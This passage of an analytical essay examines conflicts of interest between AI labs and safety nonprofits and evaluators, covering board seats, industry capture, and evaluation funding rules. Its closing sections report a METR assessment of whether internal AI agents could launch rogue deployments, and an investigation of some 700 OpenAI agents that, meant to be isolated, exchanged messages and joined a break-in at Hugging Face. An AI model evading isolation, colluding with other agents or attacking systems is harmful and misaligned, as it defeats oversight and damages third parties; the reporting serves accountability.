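He did not think OpenAI, or the industry as a whole, was on track to make this risk acceptable. But he thought a single developer could do a lot without waiting for governments, such as slowing its own work, sharing evidence about the risks and helping to write common safety standards. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

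Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard his presence on the board is no reason to trust the company.

His argument depends on the committee having real power. Its formal powers come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, part of the deal that let the company restructure. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in those areas. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The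 company must also give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable.

Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected OpenAI's safety committee to have a "pretty active role" (KPBS, 2025). Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, would not say whether it had ever halted a release (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested delays twice and that its requests for information had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back.

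The committee's capacity is less certain. Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that its part-time members had dedicated staff, or that anyone had told them about the agents' messages in May. OpenAI also has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. This gap is serious for Christiano's purposes because the danger he describes could arise inside the lab before any release.

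The appointment also met a legal requirement. The California agreement and a similar condition reported in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required the foundation to find, within a year, a second director who would not sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, notes that the foundation did so about six weeks before the deadline and suggests that publicity was a motive.

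Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on testing frontier models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The broader recusal makes sense, since a director of OpenAI's parent charity should not judge rival companies' models for the government. But the government then loses some of the expertise that OpenAI gained, because he will no longer help with the work he knows best.

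Two months later he was still criticising the labs in public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, adding that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He spoke as a private citizen and not for the board. Having a board seat clearly had not stopped him from criticising the labs, though nobody can know what he would have said without it.

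This is some evidence that a person can help govern an organisation and still criticise it, but it is less relevant to lab staff on nonprofit boards. Christiano brought outside expertise to a committee that can stop a lab from releasing a model, whereas Graepel's seat at CAIF gives the charity no power over Google DeepMind. Christiano also does not work for the company he criticised, while a Google DeepMind employee who backed a damaging report about the company would be risking their job.

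His standard for OpenAI would work for nonprofits too. Outsiders could judge a nonprofit's independence by whether it publishes unwelcome findings about its board members' employers, rather than by what it says about its independence.

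## The case that lab leaders on the board lead to capture

A nonprofit can publish unwelcome findings about a lab only if somebody proposes the study, finds money for it and is willing to state the results bluntly. Opponents of board ties think a lab employee on the board makes each of these steps a little less likely. In the strongest version of their argument, sincere people make many reasonable decisions that happen to suit the lab, without lying, breaking a rule or even noticing a change.

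### Influence that nobody intends

Critics often compare AI companies with tobacco companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the two industries' dealings with universities. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer and cigarette sales fell, tobacco companies set up a council to fund outside scientists. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million, mostly on research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looked for ones that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the research was good, and the scientists did not have to lie, because the lawyers had already chosen which questions to fund.

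Lawsuits later revealed that the tobacco companies did this on purpose. Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse technology companies of the same intent, because they say they cannot prove it, but they think industry money distorts research anyway. Academics who need grants drift towards questions funders like, and people who spend years around a company tend to absorb its view of what the problems are.

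They checked how common such ties are among computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. If student funding and past jobs are also counted, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie. Another 16 had published too little about their funding to classify. The rate of direct funding was also 58% among all AI faculty, so companies do not seem to have singled out the ethicists. These figures show that the ties are widespread, but not that they changed anyone's research.

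Abdalla and Abdalla admit that their analogy between technology and tobacco companies is imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They used it partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", after early readers insisted that peer review would protect them from influence.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives a better explanation of how honest researchers can produce a distorted field, through a process it calls "industrial selection". For example, ten researchers might honestly disagree about whether a company's product is harmful. The company funds the three who doubt the harm and doesn't interfere with their work. Those three publish more, win promotion and train more students. After some years most of the field doubts the harm, though none of the original ten has changed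 their mind.

Honest choices of method can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the statistical standards in studies that Meta, the owner of Facebook, published or took part in. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. One Meta study of benefits to well-being used a threshold of 0.1. A joint study of the 2020 US election found that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers had tested many outcomes, so they corrected for chance findings. This raised the p-value to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant. The correction is good practice, but the result would have counted as an effect under the standards used in the well-being study.

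Whittaker (2021) argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that industry influence starts with dependence. In Whittaker's account, recent advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, so academics who want to study modern AI need those companies' help. Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped university research and punished dissenters. *Capital and CHI* (2025) develops a related idea, "technological capture", for research on how people use computers. Both papers offer theory rather than measurement. If Whittaker is right, a nonprofit that needs a lab's models would depend on the lab even with no lab employee on its board.

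### How a lab employee could change a nonprofit's work

The board hires the chief executive, so a lab employee on the board can affect a nonprofit for years through one appointment. Suppose one strong finalist wants to test models in cooperation with the labs, and another wants to campaign for a law that would stop the labs from training larger ones. The lab employee may sincerely think the candidate who favours cooperation is better informed, and the other board members may defer to the one colleague who knows the industry. The new director then hires staff with similar views, so industrial selection happens without any company money.

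If lab leaders on a board influenced its choice of executive director, outsiders would see a run of executive directors who favour working with labs, and research plans that move the same way. But a small nonprofit may appoint only two or three executive directors in a decade, and boards rarely publish their shortlists. In December 2020 the Partnership on AI announced in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* that Lyons, its executive director, would leave at the end of January 2021 and that Rebecca Finlay would become acting director. The board chair, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, wrote the statement with Lyons. Nothing suggests that Microsoft's interests affected the choice, but outsiders could hardly have told if they had.

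Staff can also drop an idea before the board hears of it. A researcher might be choosing between a technical paper and a study of whether a lab has kept its safety promises. If the lab's head of policy sits on the board, the technical paper looks like less trouble. The nonprofit's chief executive never has to veto anything, and the board minutes would show no interference. An outsider could check whether the nonprofit publishes less about the board member's employer than similar groups do, but a gap might only mean that its staff specialise in something else.

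Abdalla and Abdalla give the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, as an example of a possible gap. The institute gets about a third of its funding from industry, and its faculty has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. It has some of the best-known researchers on fairness in AI, yet Abdalla and Abdalla found it mostly quiet about ethical problems that its funders cause. They concede that the funding may not be the reason. Mohamed Abdalla himself received money from the institute and had interned at Google, and he disclosed both in the paper, so these ties do not stop everyone from speaking out.

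A funder's influence is easier to see when the funder punishes people openly. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. After one episode like that, people can work out what to avoid without being told.

A nonprofit can also spend its time on valuable work that doesn't examine the lab. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how companies shift attention from a product's design to its users. Coca-Cola funded research on obesity and lack of exercise, and Facebook produced a study that attributed polarisation more to users than to its algorithm. A lab employee on a nonprofit's board might likewise suggest more research on how criminals misuse AI. The suggestion could be sincere and the research useful, but the nonprofit would have less time to study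 how the lab trains its models.

Public statements can become softer even when the research is sound. Leaked documents cited by Abdalla and Abdalla showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. At a nonprofit, the pressure could be milder, such as a lab employee remarking that a draft press release seems unfair. The drafts would be the best evidence, but nonprofits seldom publish them. An outsider could instead check whether a nonprofit describes one lab's failures more mildly than similar failures elsewhere. When Carlsmith announced his move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, he said that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff but was speaking only for himself. Readers can't know whether he would have written it differently had nobody at Anthropic seen it first.

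Even people who know a writer's work well can disagree about whether it has softened. In a public discussion of Christiano's statement on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, one reader thought he had toned it down because he was now a director. Another found it starker than his earlier writing and suggested that the growing danger had outweighed any caution due to his new role.

Some nonprofit staff hope to work at a lab one day. Labs usually pay much more than nonprofits, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, has recommended that talented engineers join Anthropic. A board member from a lab might later be a researcher's boss or referee. A study of nonprofit staff's writings could check whether those who later joined labs had been gentler on them beforehand. But people who admire a lab are more likely both to praise it and to apply for a job there, so this pattern would not prove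 that hoping for a job had changed what they wrote.

People also move from labs to nonprofits. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would join METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Nonprofit jobs give some lab staff a way to become critics, which works against the pull of lab salaries.

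Finally, a company can gain credit from the association whether or not it affects the research. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, the tobacco industry's side showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that its council had funded. A lab could similarly mention its executive's seat on a safety charity's board, for example at a hearing on a new law. This effect is the easiest to observe, because the company has to claim the credit in public. It is much harder to find out whether anyone believed the claim and went easier on the company as a result.

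Christiano's appointment prompted this complaint. The OpenAI Foundation highlighted his "government experience spanning two administrations". *OpenAI Report Card* raised the suspicion that OpenAI wanted good publicity during an uproar over its safety practices, and pointed out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also still sat on the company's board. Christiano had said that joining was not an endorsement, but he also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the board and the company's leaders took the risks, and a company can quote that remark without the disclaimer.

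### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Critics have for years accused the Partnership on AI of lending credibility to companies. Abdalla and Abdalla cite members who concluded that the American Civil Liberties Union, MIT and other nonprofits had no power in the partnership, and that their presence served a "legitimating function".

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, about a year after joining. It had said in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and that it wanted binding safeguards. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a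 complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's publications would never match that position.

Terah Lyons, then still the executive director, replied through the press that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years (VentureBeat, *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020). Her examples of progress included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos). She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

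VentureBeat also reported facts that fit the capture argument. The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition without saying whether anyone should use it, and two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. It also had not produced research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. But more than half of its 100-odd members were nonprofits or similar groups, and it had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Companies may have blocked a position on facial recognition, or the members may have disagreed. Outsiders could not easily tell, because the Partnership rarely said which members had contributed to a policy paper.

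### The Constellation resignation

In protest at Christiano's appointment in September 2026, a researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI gave up membership of Constellation, the AI safety research centre that Redwood's chair runs. The researcher said that AI companies had heavily captured AI safety over the previous decade, and that understanding how this happened was the field's most important lesson. The researcher also said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the researcher, to act with too little integrity. The researcher took Christiano's new role as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies, and left Constellation because Christiano seemed to be the biggest influence on its strategy. Another participant in the discussion doubted that he had so much influence, since he had written much less for the community after joining the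 government.

His later conduct counts against the prediction of silence, since he was criticising AI developers in public within about two months.

Readers in the same discussion also suspected that Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a company, when he left OpenAI in 2021. He had never mentioned one in public. The readers thought such an agreement would matter because an independent director on a safety committee is useful only if he will speak out when something goes wrong.

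Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement and had not addressed it publicly, and he explained at length how that had happened. One of the people who had raised the concern found his reply fairly reasonable. Another asked about a published summary, according to which the agreement also banned signers for life from interfering with OpenAI's relations with staff and investors, and let the company wipe out the value of their shares if they revealed the agreement. Christiano disagreed with the summary's legal and practical analysis. He added that he had no OpenAI shares when he joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government agency where he advised on AI, and has none now.

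If so, OpenAI can no longer threaten him with the loss of shares. But the episode supports the critics on one point, because for about five years outsiders who noticed that he had not criticised OpenAI on some subject could not have considered the agreement as a possible reason. A nonprofit's board might also not know what a member from a lab has promised not to say.

### Agreement or capture

People who defend cooperation with labs can reply that critics mistake agreement for capture. Someone who believes that labs can make AI safer will naturally work with them, recruit their staff to boards and publish research they can use, and may have held that belief before forming any ties to the labs. Access Now wanted bans that many other people oppose for reasons unrelated to company money, so the Partnership's refusal to back them is weak evidence of capture.

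*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) has the same difficulty. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many people in AI safety came from it. Williams objects that it has grown too close to AI companies and is too open to handing the future to AI. The closeness could be evidence of capture, but people could be open to handing over the future because of their views about what would be good, even if they had never met anyone from a lab.

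Critics can correctly answthat industrial selection works through sincere agreement, so sincerity doesn't rule out capture, but this makes their argument harder to test. If agreement with labs counts as evidence of capture, and a lack of evidence is taken to mean that capture is subtle, no nonprofit could ever show that it hasn't been captured. Critics would do better to compare a nonprofit's positions before and after a lab employee joined the board, or to find people whose views changed after a lab hired them.

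Another defence is that people can specialise. In the discussion of Christiano's appointment, one participant thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stay independent and speak freely. Another replied that it was crazy for people to have to choose, and struggled to find a writer who could replace Christiano's public commentary.

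Specialisation makes more sense for individuals than for the nonprofits whose boards they join. If an adviser goes quiet after joining a lab, one voice is lost, and everyone can see where the adviser works. But a lab executive who joins a charity's board while keeping the lab job may make the charity's whole staff more cautious, and readers who rely on the charity as an independent voice might not know that anything had changed.

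## The case for allowing the ties under rules

People who would allow board ties under rules think disclosure and recusal keep most of the benefit of having a lab employee on the board and remove most of the danger. They accept that the employee has a conflict of interest, but they think a field this small will always have such conflicts. In their view, organisations should limit the worst ones, disclose the rest, and settle in advance who may take part in which decisions.

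The managers of one grantmaking fund in the effective altruism community expected to make many of their grants to people they already knew, so they decided that few conflicts should block a grant or force a manager to withdraw completely. In return, they aimed to be very open about their conflicts.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument about himself when he began advising on safety standards for labs. His wife is president and a co-founder of Anthropic, and she also owned shares in OpenAI. She had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. Karnofsky said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing all this to anyone who might not know, and that he might limit himself to advice without any formal powers. He expected many opinions on the standards to come from the labs' own employees, and thought they could not be excluded because of their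 conflict of interest. Through his marriage, Redwood had a family tie to Anthropic while he was on its board, well before he took a job at Anthropic.

### GovAI and Allan Dafoe

GovAI had to write its rules to account for Allan Dafoe's job at DeepMind. When it announced in 2021 that it would leave Oxford, it planned for Dafoe to co-lead the new nonprofit while working at the company. Many kinds of AI regulation could move the share price of Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind. GovAI's research agenda included when the state should step in and what legal tools it could use to control AI companies. A reader asked publicly how GovAI could study such regulation under this arrangement, and how Dafoe's job would affect that part of the agenda, including what GovAI might avoid doing.

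The reader also claimed that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, but later withdrew that claim. The objection doesn't depend on it. Alphabet's governance guidelines at the time required each of its senior vice presidents to own at least $6 million of its stock, to align their interests with shareholders'. Dafoe was not that senior, but the rule shows that the company deliberately ties its leaders' wealth to its share price.

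GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It said most of its policy work so far had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not settled its rules on conflicts of interest but expected to have at least two: people from industry, policy or academia would not make up a majority of the board, and anyone with a clear conflict over a job candidate or a piece of research, such as a ranking of how responsibly the labs behaved, would step aside from the decision.

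These plans dealt with part of the critics' case. If the rule on candidates applied to the board, a lab employee might have to stay out of choosing a director who had campaigned against that lab. But the reader had also asked about work that GovAI might avoid, and if nobody proposes a ranking, there is no decision for anyone to step aside from. Critics could even treat the cautious policy work as a sign that industry had captured GovAI. That would be unfair, since GovAI had done most of the work before Dafoe took the job at DeepMind.

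Before relaunching, GovAI changed the plan and made Dafoe chair of its advisory board instead of co-leader. It has not said whether the public question had anything to do with the change.

Under the written policy that followed, GovAI asks people with a moderate conflict of interest to recuse themselves from the decision. People with a strong conflict must also withhold their opinions and anything else that could plausibly bias the outcome. The rule for strong conflicts is stricter than some medical rules. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with ties to an affected company join the discussion but not vote, which is close to how GovAI treats a moderate conflict.

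GovAI's policy does not define "moderate" or "strong", or name who decides between them. A ranking of labs would presumably have given Dafoe a strong conflict. A paper on whether governments should license AI developers is harder to classify, because licensing would affect Google DeepMind and all its competitors. If GovAI had called that conflict strong too, it would have lost its founder's advice on much of its subject, but if it had called it moderate, Dafoe could have argued against licensing and then left before the decision.

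The policy page is also several years old. It describes GovAI as a project under the legal authority of Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several projects, and says the advisory board will become the board of trustees once GovAI is independent. It calls Dafoe's employer DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in April 2023, so it was probably written before then. GovAI has since become an American charity with a British subsidiary.

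Dafoe is no longer on GovAI's board. GovAI's *Team* lists four directors: Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner. It lists Dafoe among the affiliates, a large group of people who mostly work elsewhere. A copy of the page from August 2025 has the same four directors plus the philosopher Toby Ord, and Dafoe was already an affiliate. The Oxford Martin School's biography, which puts him on the board, is therefore out of date, and GovAI is not one of the nonprofits that now have a lab employee as a director. Neither list gives a date or a reason for the change, but Dafoe gave up his role between the writing of the policy and August 2025. He may have left while the board was still advisory, in which case he never sat on the legal board.

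GovAI's present board has no current lab employees but does have some experience of labs. McCauley and Toner were both directors of OpenAI when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. But three of the four directors work at universities, counting Toner's think tank, which is part of Georgetown. Academics thus hold the majority that GovAI's plan for a mixed board was meant to avoid, though this is a much smaller worry than a majority from industry.

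The recusal rule still covers Dafoe because it applies to "team members and affiliates". Three other affiliates also work at Google DeepMind. The rule does not mention directors, so if GovAI recruited a director from a lab, it would have to decide whether a director counts as a team member.

### Three sets of rules compared

METR and Apollo Research test advanced models, so they deal with labs more directly than GovAI does. The conflict rules in Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) mostly cover the terms on which it accepts paid work.

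| Subject | GovAI | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for evaluations | No stated rule | Has accepted no funding from AI companies | Generally asks for the market rate; the fee cannot depend on the outcome |
| Company grants and investments | Does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations | Has accepted no funding from AI companies | Refuses them from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
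| Donations from lab employees | Refuses any gift it thinks might compromise its work | Refuses them from employees of frontier labs | No stated rule |
| Free use of models | No stated rule | Accepts it | No stated rule |
| Staff with a conflict | Recusal, and silence if the conflict is strong | Reduces the conflict or discloses it | Recusal from the evaluation for anyone with a financial interest |
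| Lab employee as director | No stated bar | No stated bar in its public summary | No stated bar |

The word "currently" weakens GovAI's rule on company money. The reader who asked about Dafoe had also suggested a lasting ban, pointing out that an organisation could go easy on a company just because it might want money from it later. GovAI did not rule out taking company money in the future.

METR's rule on employees' donations has become stricter. In 2025 it was willing to take money from lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Now, according to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees. The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through a fund or foundation, and a lab employee could otherwise ask one to send the money.

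Apollo's recusal rule is narrower than GovAI's. It covers only financial interests, so an evaluator who owned shares in OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models, but one whose closest friend had trained them could. It also covers only the evaluation itself, so a director who owned such shares could still vote on whether Apollo should do more work for OpenAI.

### Should the labs pay for their own evaluations?

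METR and Apollo made opposite choices about fees, and both present their choice as a way to protect their work.

Apollo Research wants AI evaluation to develop into something like the larger, established industries, and thinks evaluators should get fair pay. It asks for a market rate until the field has something better. To limit what else the money can buy, its other rules bar a lab from offering more for a favourable result or adding a grant or an investment to the contract. A fee also has an advantage over a grant because the lab owes it once the work is done, whereas a grant is a favour the lab may not repeat. If evaluators don't charge the labs, donors end up paying to inspect the products of some very rich companies.

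METR argues that independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. It can use donations for studies that no lab would have bought, while a paid evaluator mostly studies what a client has ordered.

The trouble with fees is that evaluators want repeat business. Suppose a lab releases four models a year and pays for an evaluation of each. The contract can forbid any link between the fee and the result, but the lab can still hire someone else for the next model. An evaluator that gets half its income from that lab knows this without being told. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are so small that they could come to depend on the companies they assess, sometimes on just one. It adds that some of their staff may come from AI companies and still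 own shares they cannot sell for some time. Apollo's recusal rule would cover the conflict created by the shares, but none of Apollo's published rules limits how much of its income may come from one client.

METR refuses the labs' money but still depends on them. It uses large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, and a lab could withdraw these or METR's access to unreleased models. METR's position still seems safer than that of a small evaluator with paying clients. Losing one lab's tokens would make some of METR's research harder, while losing a main client could leave the evaluator unable to pay its staff.

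Evaluation is also expensive. METR hires people who might otherwise work at the labs, and it has said that fundraising limits how many it can recruit. Yet it has been unusually good at raising money. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A new evaluator without such donors may have to choose between charging the labs and closing.

Donations may not be enough for long, because governments have begun to require audits, and few donors will want to pay for a rich company's legal compliance. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance with the law.

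Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has suggested ways for labs to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that he raised the ideas of a common fund for the whole industry and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Under that rule, an evaluator could no longer win its next contract by pleasing the lab, which removes the main objection to fees, but the rule's success would depend on who chose the evaluator. Brundage was most confident that evaluators need an explicit policy, because otherwise they will drift towards the auditees' money and weak standards, and he cited financial auditing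 as a warning.

Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, accepts money from lab employees and publishes the share. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the nonprofit's 2025 revenue came as unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. METR would have had to refuse that 38%. Transluce received nothing from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. Its readers know the size of the tie, which most charities don't tell them. They don't know whether the Anthropic money came from two people or fifty, and two large donors would have more influence. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether readers make good use of such disclosures.

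### Ties that the rules miss

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has tried to set a common minimum with its AEF-1 standard, which requires evaluators to have a public conflict of interest policy and complete a checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026), one of the researchers who described industrial selection, looked for gaps in the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

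The checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the company under evaluation or its direct competitors. The answer can truthfully be no for someone who left the company last month or expects to join it next month. Bak-Coleman gives an example of each from METR. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his old job. One of the evaluators who assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered "No" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR kept its promise to report conflicts it had not removed, but it left the evaluator on the assessment. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

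The standard covers shares owned by an evaluator's spouse or dependants, but apparently not those owned by a sister or father. It forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. This could matter for Goodfire, which OpenAI named in November 2026 as one of the outside groups that would assess it from within. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

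Friendships are harder to regulate than shareholdings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR also said it worked out of Constellation, a research centre that is run by Redwood's chair and hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR could not pass the independence rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. That test is probably too strict for a field in which so many people know each other. But if the field is too small to meet it, outsiders have a reason to trust its evaluations less than they trust an audit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have also attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a tie that financial rules would not remove.

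The largest gap in the rules concerns who can sit on the board. GovAI, METR and Apollo have no published rule that would stop a lab's chief executive from becoming a director. Transluce comes closest, because its policy counts board members as "personnel". A director who oversees an evaluation must report any conflict, and Transluce may then recuse the director or apply closer scrutiny. But the policy guarantees recusal only from "carrying out" evaluations, which directors rarely do. A lab's head of policy could therefore sit on Transluce's board and vote on its budget and its next chief executive without breaking the policy.

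Evaluators probably wrote their rules this way because each evaluation involves a named company and a named team, so everyone can tell who should step aside. A director can influence everything the board decides, so a recusal rule strict enough to control that influence would make a lab employee on the board little more than an adviser.

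## Whether access to the labs depends on a board seat

A nonprofit might accept a board member who could do little more than advise if that person could get its researchers access to a lab. Supporters of board ties sometimes suggest that a nonprofit needs a lab employee on its board to get any access at all. A weaker claim is that the seat improves its access. Opponents can answer that access makes a nonprofit dependent on the lab regardless of who sits on its board. METR has published the terms of much of its work with labs, so its record is useful for checking these claims.

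METR's access to the labs predates most of the rules that now govern it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations back to March 2023, when METR, then a team inside the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in partnership with the two companies. Two of the center's officers had close links to those companies, Paul Christiano through his old job at OpenAI and Holden Karnofsky through his marriage, but neither is known to have worked for a lab at the time.

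Some research doesn't need a lab's permission. METR tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement, because DeepSeek lets anyone download them. With most American models, outsiders can test only what the public can buy, unless the lab agrees to give them more access.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR began a trial assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR concluded that the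 agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets could be made public. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing.

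The companies kept a good deal of control in other ways. Any of them could leave silently any time before it approved the use of its information. A fifth company could therefore have joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn without readers knowing.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective call. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

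METR said openly that it accepted these terms because it needs strong working relationships with the companies, and that this need affected the project's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and its summary gives no examples of the ones it did contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities.

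Leaving out a claim you cannot defend is ordinary editing, but the missing comparisons seem a bigger loss. A regulator with a small staff would want to know which of the four labs to visit first, and a lab that did well might have used the result to embarrass its rivals into improving. METR probably could not have got all four to take part if it had planned to rank them, but without the comparisons, readers lost information they could have used.

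One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true of any single company, but when several take part, one that refuses may look as if it has something to hide, which gives the evaluator some leverage. The evaluator lost much of that leverage because the exit was silent.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's next large test of access came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 29 July, eight days after disclosing the attack, OpenAI agreed to let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. They took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages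 and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit, OpenAI had given them another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, found through a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board. They also received 1.2 million entries from the board itself and talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The return visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly, so a company that didn't invite them back could have kept its promises and still left the public with a worse account.

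The agreement limited what they could ask. It covered events from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the part of the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that came after 13 July. OpenAI had added one of the seven questions they could answer, on whether the test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The test had contributed, because perhaps 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. The question was reasonable, but the answer moves some of the blame from the model to the test.

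The investigators could not consider whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were good enough. The Decoder reported that METR wants people who investigate such incidents to be able to search a model's training data for similar behaviour, which these investigators could not do. They also could not query the research model that had done most of the hacking, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

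OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and the investigators say it made no other redactions that mattered to their conclusions. Its other comments led them to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but readers can't tell from the report where the emphasis changed.

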